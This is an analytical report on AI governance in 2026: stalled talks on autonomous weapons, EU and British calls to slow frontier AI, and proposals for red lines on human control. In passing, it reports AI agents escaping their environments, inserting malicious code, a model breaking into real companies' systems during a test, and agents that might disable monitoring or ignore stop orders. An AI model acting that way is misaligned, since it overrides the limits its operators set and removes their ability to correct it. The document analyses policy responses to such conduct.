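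A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how closed talks weakened it. By Thursday evening diplomats had bracketed all its operative parts and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", which nobody could fully explain. This then became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

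At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had gone.

The expert group therefore has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Russia's legal argument is close to Britain's, although Britain has voted for UN resolutions that Russia opposed. Most of the governments taking part replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

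Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate diluted. The outcome goes slightly further than the old mandate, under which the experts formulated only "elements" of an instrument. However, it contains no red line, because it does not require states to forbid anything. Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

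Some supporters now want to negotiate elsewhere. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process like the one that produced the 1997 mine ban. Willing states could then agree on a prohibition without Russian or American consent. Britain joined the mine ban and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions although Russia and the United States stayed out of both, which weakens its claim that rules on autonomous weapons must include every country likely to build them.

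British ministers had shown no interest in that route. In an answer on 20 October 2026, published as UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran said Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI through UN discussions, an international process on responsible military AI and work with NATO. She did not mention a treaty.

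## The Commission backs slowing frontier AI, and Parliament asks for a treaty, September to November 2026

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed a slowdown in the development of frontier AI in her State of the Union address, the annual speech that sets out the Commission's plans to the European Parliament. In November, Parliament asked for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

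### What von der Leyen said and promised

Von der Leyen warned that more capable models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, 2026). She mentioned AI agents that had escaped from their environments or inserted malicious code. According to Rudl's *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2026), she called such incidents only a small foretaste and said developers had been raising the alarm since the attack on Hugging Face.

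Two days later, Google disclosed another case, in which one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed login details, treating the companies as part of the exercise.

Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier" repeated the words of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an essay of 12 September, he had urged rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside them. He also urged them to seek an exemption from American competition law so they could coordinate. Stanciuc (2026) records in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gave laboratories a reason to build safely.

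The speech relied heavily on these executives. Von der Leyen said they wanted to slow down on "self-recursive models", apparently meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too", she said. A company's warning about its own product deserves some weight because it may invite regulation, but the leading laboratories could also gain from an agreed slowdown that kept their rivals behind. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complained to Soares and Jahangir that the speech had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

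The European Commission's official summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists two measures on frontier safety. The Commission would bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support the industry's efforts to pace development. It would also keep working with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. In the speech, von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom among those partners.

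She gave no date for the meeting and did not name the AI companies she would invite. Five weeks later a commissioner described the EU's international plans to Parliament, but the meeting does not appear in press coverage of that debate. The meeting's stated purpose was to help with the companies' own efforts, and the Commission had not proposed any limit for them to discuss.

### Why a slower pace is not a red line

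Von der Leyen's call to "slow down" falls well short of a red line because it does not name a forbidden act or outcome. A laboratory could comply by taking twelve months instead of four to build a model that can improve itself. The extra eight months would be valuable if testers and legislators used them well. A moratorium would go further, but von der Leyen did not propose one.

Checking compliance would also require deciding how to measure pace. Governments could limit the computing power a company uses for training each year, or require it to wait before using a new model for research. These rules would slow different parts of the work. The speech did not specify either one, and it could not bind the EU or any company.

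Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called von der Leyen "unusually direct" about the risks. He told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control.

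That last question suggests a much stricter rule than the AI Act's. Under the Act, developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission has to justify any decision to withdraw a model. Uuk's approach would require developers to demonstrate control. They probably cannot do so yet, so a strict rule might stop every frontier release. Under a looser rule, officials would have to decide how much evidence was enough, and companies would argue with them.

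Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen stressed guardrails when her Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate. His criticism applies more to the delayed rules for high-risk uses than to the rules for frontier models, because the AI Omnibus left frontier developers' duties almost unchanged.

### Virkkunen says existing rules are enough

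On 9 October Henna Virkkunen told Reuters that the EU's existing rules could deal with rogue AI. The News International quotes her as saying "we in Europe are well equipped" and that the AI Act covers "the whole life cycle" of the most capable models. Some technology companies had complained that the Act was already out of date. She replied that legislators had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

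The Commission had by then sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, including Chinese ones. Dunya News reported that these could lead to fines of up to 7 per cent of global turnover. That maximum applies to banned uses of AI, while a developer that neglects its duties for a frontier model can be fined up to 3 per cent.

Members of Parliament who had worked on the law shared her confidence when responding to a former Anthropic researcher's warnings that AI could go rogue. Michael McNamara said the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario", and Brando Benifei said Europe now had to fully enforce the duties for systemic-risk models, LaCasse writes in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*.

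Virkkunen's confidence is partly compatible with von der Leyen's call for a slowdown. The AI Act requires each developer to assess and reduce the risks of its own model. A slowdown concerns the pace of the whole industry, including models that laboratories use internally and may never sell in Europe. The Commission could have enough power to regulate individual developers and still need other governments' help to slow the industry. Von der Leyen called the Act "a crucial piece" of the guardrails, and Virkkunen wanted international rules as well.

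Her confidence is harder to reconcile with her own description of the danger. In another interview, reported by InternetUA, she said that fierce competition could lead companies to release products without enough testing. She added that developers had lost control of their own systems and that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate. She said most risks were currently in cybersecurity, but she feared that future models could help people make biological weapons.

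If evaluation is becoming less reliable, so is the AI Act's main safeguard, because the developer's risk assessment depends on tests, as would most decisions by the AI Office to overrule it. Virkkunen was right that the Commission has considerable powers over models on the European market, but without reliable tests it may not know when to use them. Her claim about the "whole life cycle" also depends on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during research, which is still disputed.

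Regulators' advice on model testing connects the two positions. Virkkunen said regulators were advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. If the AI Office came to expect three months of testing before a release, for example, new models would reach Europe later, but laboratories could still train their next models during those months.

Measured against the yardstick, her statement is almost the opposite of von der Leyen's speech. The law she was defending binds companies and lets officials check what they do, but it does not specify a behaviour that every frontier model must avoid.

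### Pacing companies based elsewhere

MEPs gave von der Leyen's plan a mixed reception. Sceptics pointed out that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe, Euronews reported in *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Virkkunen acknowledged that the most capable models came from the United States and China. The US and Chinese governments had both rejected calls to slow down, and American officials argued that a pause could give China an advantage.

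The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it cannot stop a company from training one in California or Shenzhen. It also has influence through ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already requires licences for some of ASML's exports. Tighter restrictions could slow the growth of computing power worldwide, but they would hurt one of Europe's most valuable companies and provoke the countries whose cooperation von der Leyen wanted. The measures in the Commission's summary of her speech do not include tighter export restrictions.

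In response to worries about Europe's weak position, she said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. She wanted Europe to concentrate on applying AI in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. A slowdown at the frontier would do Europe little harm under this strategy, so a European leader can easily support one, but it is hard for her to persuade Washington or Beijing to accept it.

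Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, doubted that Europe could leave frontier AI entirely to others. She told Soares and Jahangir that expertise in frontier AI, including the ability to evaluate models, builds up over time. She argued that Europe needs enough technical depth to sustain its strengths in applying AI, but does not need to win the race to build the largest models.

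### The debate of 22 October

In a debate in Strasbourg on 22 October, many MEPs supported talks with both the United States and China, and several compared the dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons. But MEPs disagreed about what Europe should ask for, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

Sergey Lagodinsky, the German Green who had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, wanted "a strategic AI restraint treaty, like we used to create for arms control". It would have binding rules, include the United States and China, and build on the Hiroshima process. That process has already produced text on advanced AI, but it comes from the G7, and China is not a member. Beijing would have to accept a starting text written by its rivals, or the negotiators would have to start again. The word "restraint" also leaves open whether the treaty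 would ban anything outright or only limit how much each side may have, as some arms control agreements do.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would have to test AI systems before putting them on the market, report incidents and accept liability for harm. His proposal addresses the yardstick's fourth question, on checking compliance, better than most. Nuclear inspectors, however, can check their findings against what a state has promised not to do. AI inspectors would need a similar standard, and compulsory testing would provide one only if governments agreed which results should stop a release.

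Arba Kokalari objected that Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. She said Europe "must also lead in developing AI" if it wanted to shape the world's rules for the technology. Lagodinsky answered that escaped agents and more sophisticated hacking were reasons to strengthen the safeguards.

The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports Kokalari. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and no plans to build any, began the campaign at the United Nations that led to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country can put a prohibition on the agenda without leading in the technology. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the core of the treaty, and it would have achieved little without them.

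Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, replied for the Commission that AI "knows no border" and listed forums where governments already discussed it, including the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the network of AI institutes. The EU wanted to advance work on evaluation, verification, peer review and security. Apart from peer review, this was largely the programme von der Leyen had announced in September. None of the forums he listed has produced a binding list of forbidden AI behaviours, so citing them did not answer Lagodinsky's demand.

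Alexandra Geese, another German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's essay and von der Leyen's use of it. Alex Agius Saliba, the Maltese Socialist, also rejected self-regulation and wanted the EU to convene a global forum with the United States, China and other technological powers.

### A treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation

Earlier in October, Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had backed a proposal for an AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. On 12 November the full Parliament asked for such an agreement in a resolution adopted by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions.

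The 1968 treaty is a much stricter model than anything the Commission had suggested. It binds its parties and forbids specific acts, with no exception for their benefits. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept inspections to verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include Britain and France, promise not to pass the weapons on and to pursue disarmament talks.

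Applying it to AI raises the problem of what to forbid. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, and making it requires large, specialised plants, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them onto a few storage drives. Advanced chips are easier to count, so an agreement might limit very large training runs, which need many of them. That limit would also cover harmless large models and would miss dangerous small ones.

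The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets some countries keep their weapons and bars all others from having them. A literal copy for AI would let the United States and China keep their frontier models and forbid everyone else to catch up. European governments would be unlikely to accept that. Their leaders met in Dublin the day after the vote to discuss Europe's own AI ambitions, among other things. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in this respect because it applies equally to all its parties. It also provides for inspections. States could similarly ban anyone from releasing a model that copies itself without authorisation, while leaving everyone free to build frontier models.

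Like Parliament's other resolutions, this one does not commit the EU, and only the Commission and the Council could open negotiations. Parliament also called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, and eight years later governments still had not opened treaty negotiations. The November vote does give Lagodinsky and his allies a parliamentary position that they can ask the Commission to respond to.

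### The Paris Call and the Commission's advisers

Three days before Parliament voted, six countries and ten companies signed a much weaker text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. France's signature does not commit the EU, because one member state cannot act for the Union.

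The signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so the Call falls short on the yardstick's first two questions. The testing promise is also hard to check, because a company can refuse an outside test by saying it was not appropriate. The alerts could be more useful, because governments learned of several of the year's escapes only when the companies disclosed them.

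On 16 November the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory body, the European Group on Ethics, published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" for AI, but they also wanted the EU to enforce the AI Act effectively and avoid weakening existing law. They differed from Virkkunen mainly in expecting that regulation would have to keep changing as the technology advanced.

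The advisers described pacing more precisely than von der Leyen had. They wrote that lower-risk applications could move faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. Under this approach, a hospital could quickly adopt software that drafts appointment letters, because staff can correct a bad letter or switch the software off. An electricity company that wanted an agent to run its grid without supervision would have to meet a much higher standard.

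The advisers also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop it, and to learn from incidents and near misses. That would help with the yardstick's fourth question. Their advice is not binding, and it still treats the most dangerous uses as risks to manage. They called safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI, which is the language of a red line, but their advice would still let the electricity company go ahead once its safeguards were good enough.

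## Britain calls for an international line on human control, November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This was closer to a red line than Ursula von der Leyen's position in September, when she backed a slower pace for frontier AI but did not name anything that developers must never do. Burnham named an outcome, the loss of human control, that he thought no country should accept.

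He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons select committees question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had asked him about companies starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister describes his answer as "drawing a line in the sand" and as the start of a new conversation.

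Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

1. Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Transparency: developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
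3. Independent checks: outside experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI for good: AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute (AISI).

### The evidence behind the warning

Burnham relied most on a four-page letter that the institute had sent him the day before. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), its director and its director of research, told him that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement with no human involvement.

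They also wrote that nobody had reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on much more capable models, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. They therefore believed, though they again called themselves highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

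That warning matters most for policy because, if it is right, a government that waits for proof will act too late. The warning also makes the danger hard to disprove, since a sceptic who sees no acceleration can be told that it would not be visible yet. The letter is good evidence that Britain's own testers are worried and that nobody has shown the safeguards will hold, but much weaker evidence that recursive self-improvement is about to happen.

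Burnham sounded more certain than his advisers. He said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and told the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes the second remark to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript Burnham makes it himself, between two quotations.

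On 28 November he had also asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of development and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. Burnham told Byrne that some people in the laboratories thought "intervention is needed".

These executives know more than any outsider about unreleased models, but they decide how much to share. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

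The third piece of evidence was a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham says the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Officials took services offline as a precaution and had found no sign that personal data had been stolen. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

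Those figures are a good reason to spend on cyber defence, and the Budget had added £500 million to a package that included it. They do little to support the line on human control, because hackers who use AI to break into a ministry have not lost control of the AI.

### What Byrne's committee had asked for

Parliament had been pressing ministers on AI regulation since September. Byrne wrote to the government about it on the 16th, and Narayan (2026), the AI minister, replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any of them.

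Byrne's committee then opened an inquiry on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

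Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed many of those in *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November. The report lists ten gaps, including insufficient controls on how companies train, contain and internally use models before release, the absence of mandatory incident reporting, and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. These three correspond roughly to Burnham's first, second and third guardrails.

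The committee wanted much of this in law, but Burnham put it forward as principles for discussion. His guardrails also do not address several other gaps the committee identified, including the lack of a power to halt a model's release, weak arrangements for compensating victims and poor protection for whistleblowers.

The committee considered five approaches: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It thought none sufficient alone. Alongside the report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a "global convention" during its G20 presidency. States usually use "convention" for a binding treaty, whereas a "compact" may be only a political declaration. Burnham's choice of "compact" leaves open the possibility of a declaration but does not rule out a treaty.

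### The guardrails and the yardstick

Burnham announced the principle and the guardrails as a basis for talks, so none of them binds Britain. They differ on the yardstick's other three questions.

| | Does it name something forbidden? | Whatever the benefit? | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core principle | Yes, humans losing control of AI | Yes, "always" | Only once governments define control |
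| Control | By implication, running AI that nobody can correct | Not stated | Partly, through tests |
| Transparency | By implication, hiding risks or incidents | Not stated | Partly, often after the event |
| Independent checks | No | No | Yes, experts either have access or they don't |
| AI for good | No | No | No |

The core principle is worded like a red line, and it goes further than anything a British prime minister had asked other states to accept on frontier AI. But most of the guardrails meant to put it into practice reduce it to risk management.

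Taken literally, the first half of the control guardrail would outlaw every language model, since all of them sometimes do things their users do not want. The second half is more useful because it can be tested. A tester could tell an agent to stop midway through a long task, or give it a chance to disable its own monitoring, and see what it does. Passing would not prove that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

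Transparency would be the easiest guardrail to turn into law. Burnham asked only for developers to be "quick", which an inspector could not enforce, but Parliament could set a deadline. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already sets one of 24 hours for reporting serious cyber-attacks. If Parliament set a similar deadline for reporting AI agents that escape from tests, a company that kept quiet for a month would clearly have broken it.

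The guardrail on independent checks forbids nothing itself, but other rules would depend on it. Burnham went further in the committee room than in Downing Street's text, suggesting that experts be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". They could then watch training runs in progress, where recursive self-improvement would begin, whereas testers who receive only finished models would see it much later. To judge whether developers are managing the risks "effectively", as Burnham wants, the experts would need to know which results count as failure. Byrne's complaint about redactions suggests that they would also need the right to publish.

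The last guardrail could be the most restrictive, though it sounds the least demanding. Burnham told the committee that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do this, because anyone can download them. A strict version would end the open release of the most capable models, a practice the committee's report associates particularly with Chinese developers. Burnham did not propose ending open release, and without that the guardrail is little more than an aspiration.

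### Banned, paused or supervised

Burnham's principle does not settle whether a laboratory may run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers while a human manager reads a weekly summary and approves the budget. The copies would design experiments, write the training code and train the next model.

A ban would require the laboratory to stop. The campaign group ControlAI has asked Britain for a regulator with a mandate to prohibit "autonomous self-improvement", unauthorised replication and models breaking out of their environments. A pause, or moratorium, would stop the laboratory until it met stated conditions, such as showing that people could still understand and correct what the copies produced. Supervision would let it carry on while embedded experts watched and the company reported anything that went wrong.

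The guardrails provide for supervision through information, checks and the ability to intervene. They assume that the work continues, and Downing Street's announcement contains neither a ban nor a moratorium. Burnham objected to AI improving itself "without human direction", making changes that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. His objection leaves room for self-improvement under human direction.

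The institute's letter points towards a stricter policy. If humans must *always* retain control, and nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, the natural conclusion is a moratorium on building such systems until developers have that evidence. Burnham accepted both premises but did not draw that conclusion.

A ban would be difficult to write. The central problem, which Jackson addresses in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, is how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. If governments prohibited companies from using AI to build AI, they would outlaw what de Zoete and Burnikell describe as current practice. If they prohibited only development without any human involvement, a laboratory could make its work legal by having a manager sign off on it. A useful rule would fall between the two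 and specify which decisions a person must make, what that person must understand first, and how much time they have to refuse.

On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These periods are more specific than anything in the guardrails, but Anthropic set them itself and can change them.

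### What Burnham left undefined

The most important gap is the meaning of "control". Britain's policy on autonomous weapons sets no fixed minimum of human involvement, which shows how broadly the word can be interpreted. If ministers applied that standard to laboratories, the manager with the weekly summary would probably meet it.

It is also unclear which humans must have control, because the control guardrail refers only to what "we" want. A company could fully control a very powerful model and use it in ways that no government or public could restrain. Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future, and in September he said that governments should make the biggest decisions about it (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

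The principle also covers "AI systems" in general, with no capability threshold or mention of military use, so it is unclear whether it would apply to an autonomous drone or a bank's fraud-detection software. Governments would have to decide who judges that a developer has lost control, and what happens next. If the company only has to pay a fine and can then continue, the line would be much weaker than its wording suggests.

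### What has changed since Sunak

In 2023 Rishi Sunak argued for testing AI before legislating. The UK Government expected evidence from its new institute to provide foundations for "technically grounded international governance".

After three years of testing, officials know much more about particular models, but the uncertainty that Sunak gave as his reason to wait remains, since the institute's directors used the words "highly uncertain" about the questions that matter most. Burnham's decision to state a principle anyway is the main break with 2023. It is sensible, because a government can declare a disaster unacceptable without knowing whether it will happen.

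Burnham's emphasis had also changed. Earlier that autumn, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could endanger the human species within ten years. When MPs asked Burnham about the dangers, he acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Britain's means of acting on the principle have changed much less. Burnham praised Sunak for setting up the institute, which he called "a global asset", and still wants Britain to convene other countries. He asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them independent evaluation. The only bill in Downing Street's announcement was the cyber security bill. Britain still does not have the promised law on frontier models, which would let it apply its principle at home.

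### Whether the G20 could agree

The G20 has a clear advantage over the testing schemes Britain has helped to run because China is a member. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so a Manchester Compact could need a separate treaty to become enforceable.

The United States will be the hardest member to persuade. It used its own presidency in 2026 to urge governments to rely on existing law and avoid creating new bodies to oversee AI. Burnham presented his principles as a start towards global guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase", presumably to make them easier for Washington to accept. Existing institutes could carry out independent checks without a new body. But the White House, which delayed AISI's access to new models in September, may resist any promise to give foreign experts access.

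The EU could easily accept the guardrails, because the AI Act already provides for incident reports and independent evaluation. It could also endorse the compact without forbidding anything new. Britain would have more to do, because it has no comparable law.

Before Burnham spoke, campaigners had called for stricter measures than he would propose. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which on 24 September urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Four days later, Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models by calling for immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies*. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared on 18 November, ten days before Burnham consulted Anthropic's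 chief executive. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* called for a ban on the technology itself. Burnham accepted the campaigners' view of the problem and shared their wish for an international agreement, but he did not adopt the limit that most of them wanted.

The timetable may be as difficult as the politics. Britain is not due to chair a G20 leaders' summit until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. If the institute's directors are right about how late the evidence may arrive, companies could pass the point he fears before diplomats finish drafting an agreement.

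Downing Street promised a first step sooner, with the institute due to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. The network of institutes already has common guidance on how to run a test. The new standards would add most if they also specified a test result at which every developer must halt, such as an agent that keeps working after its operators order it to stop.
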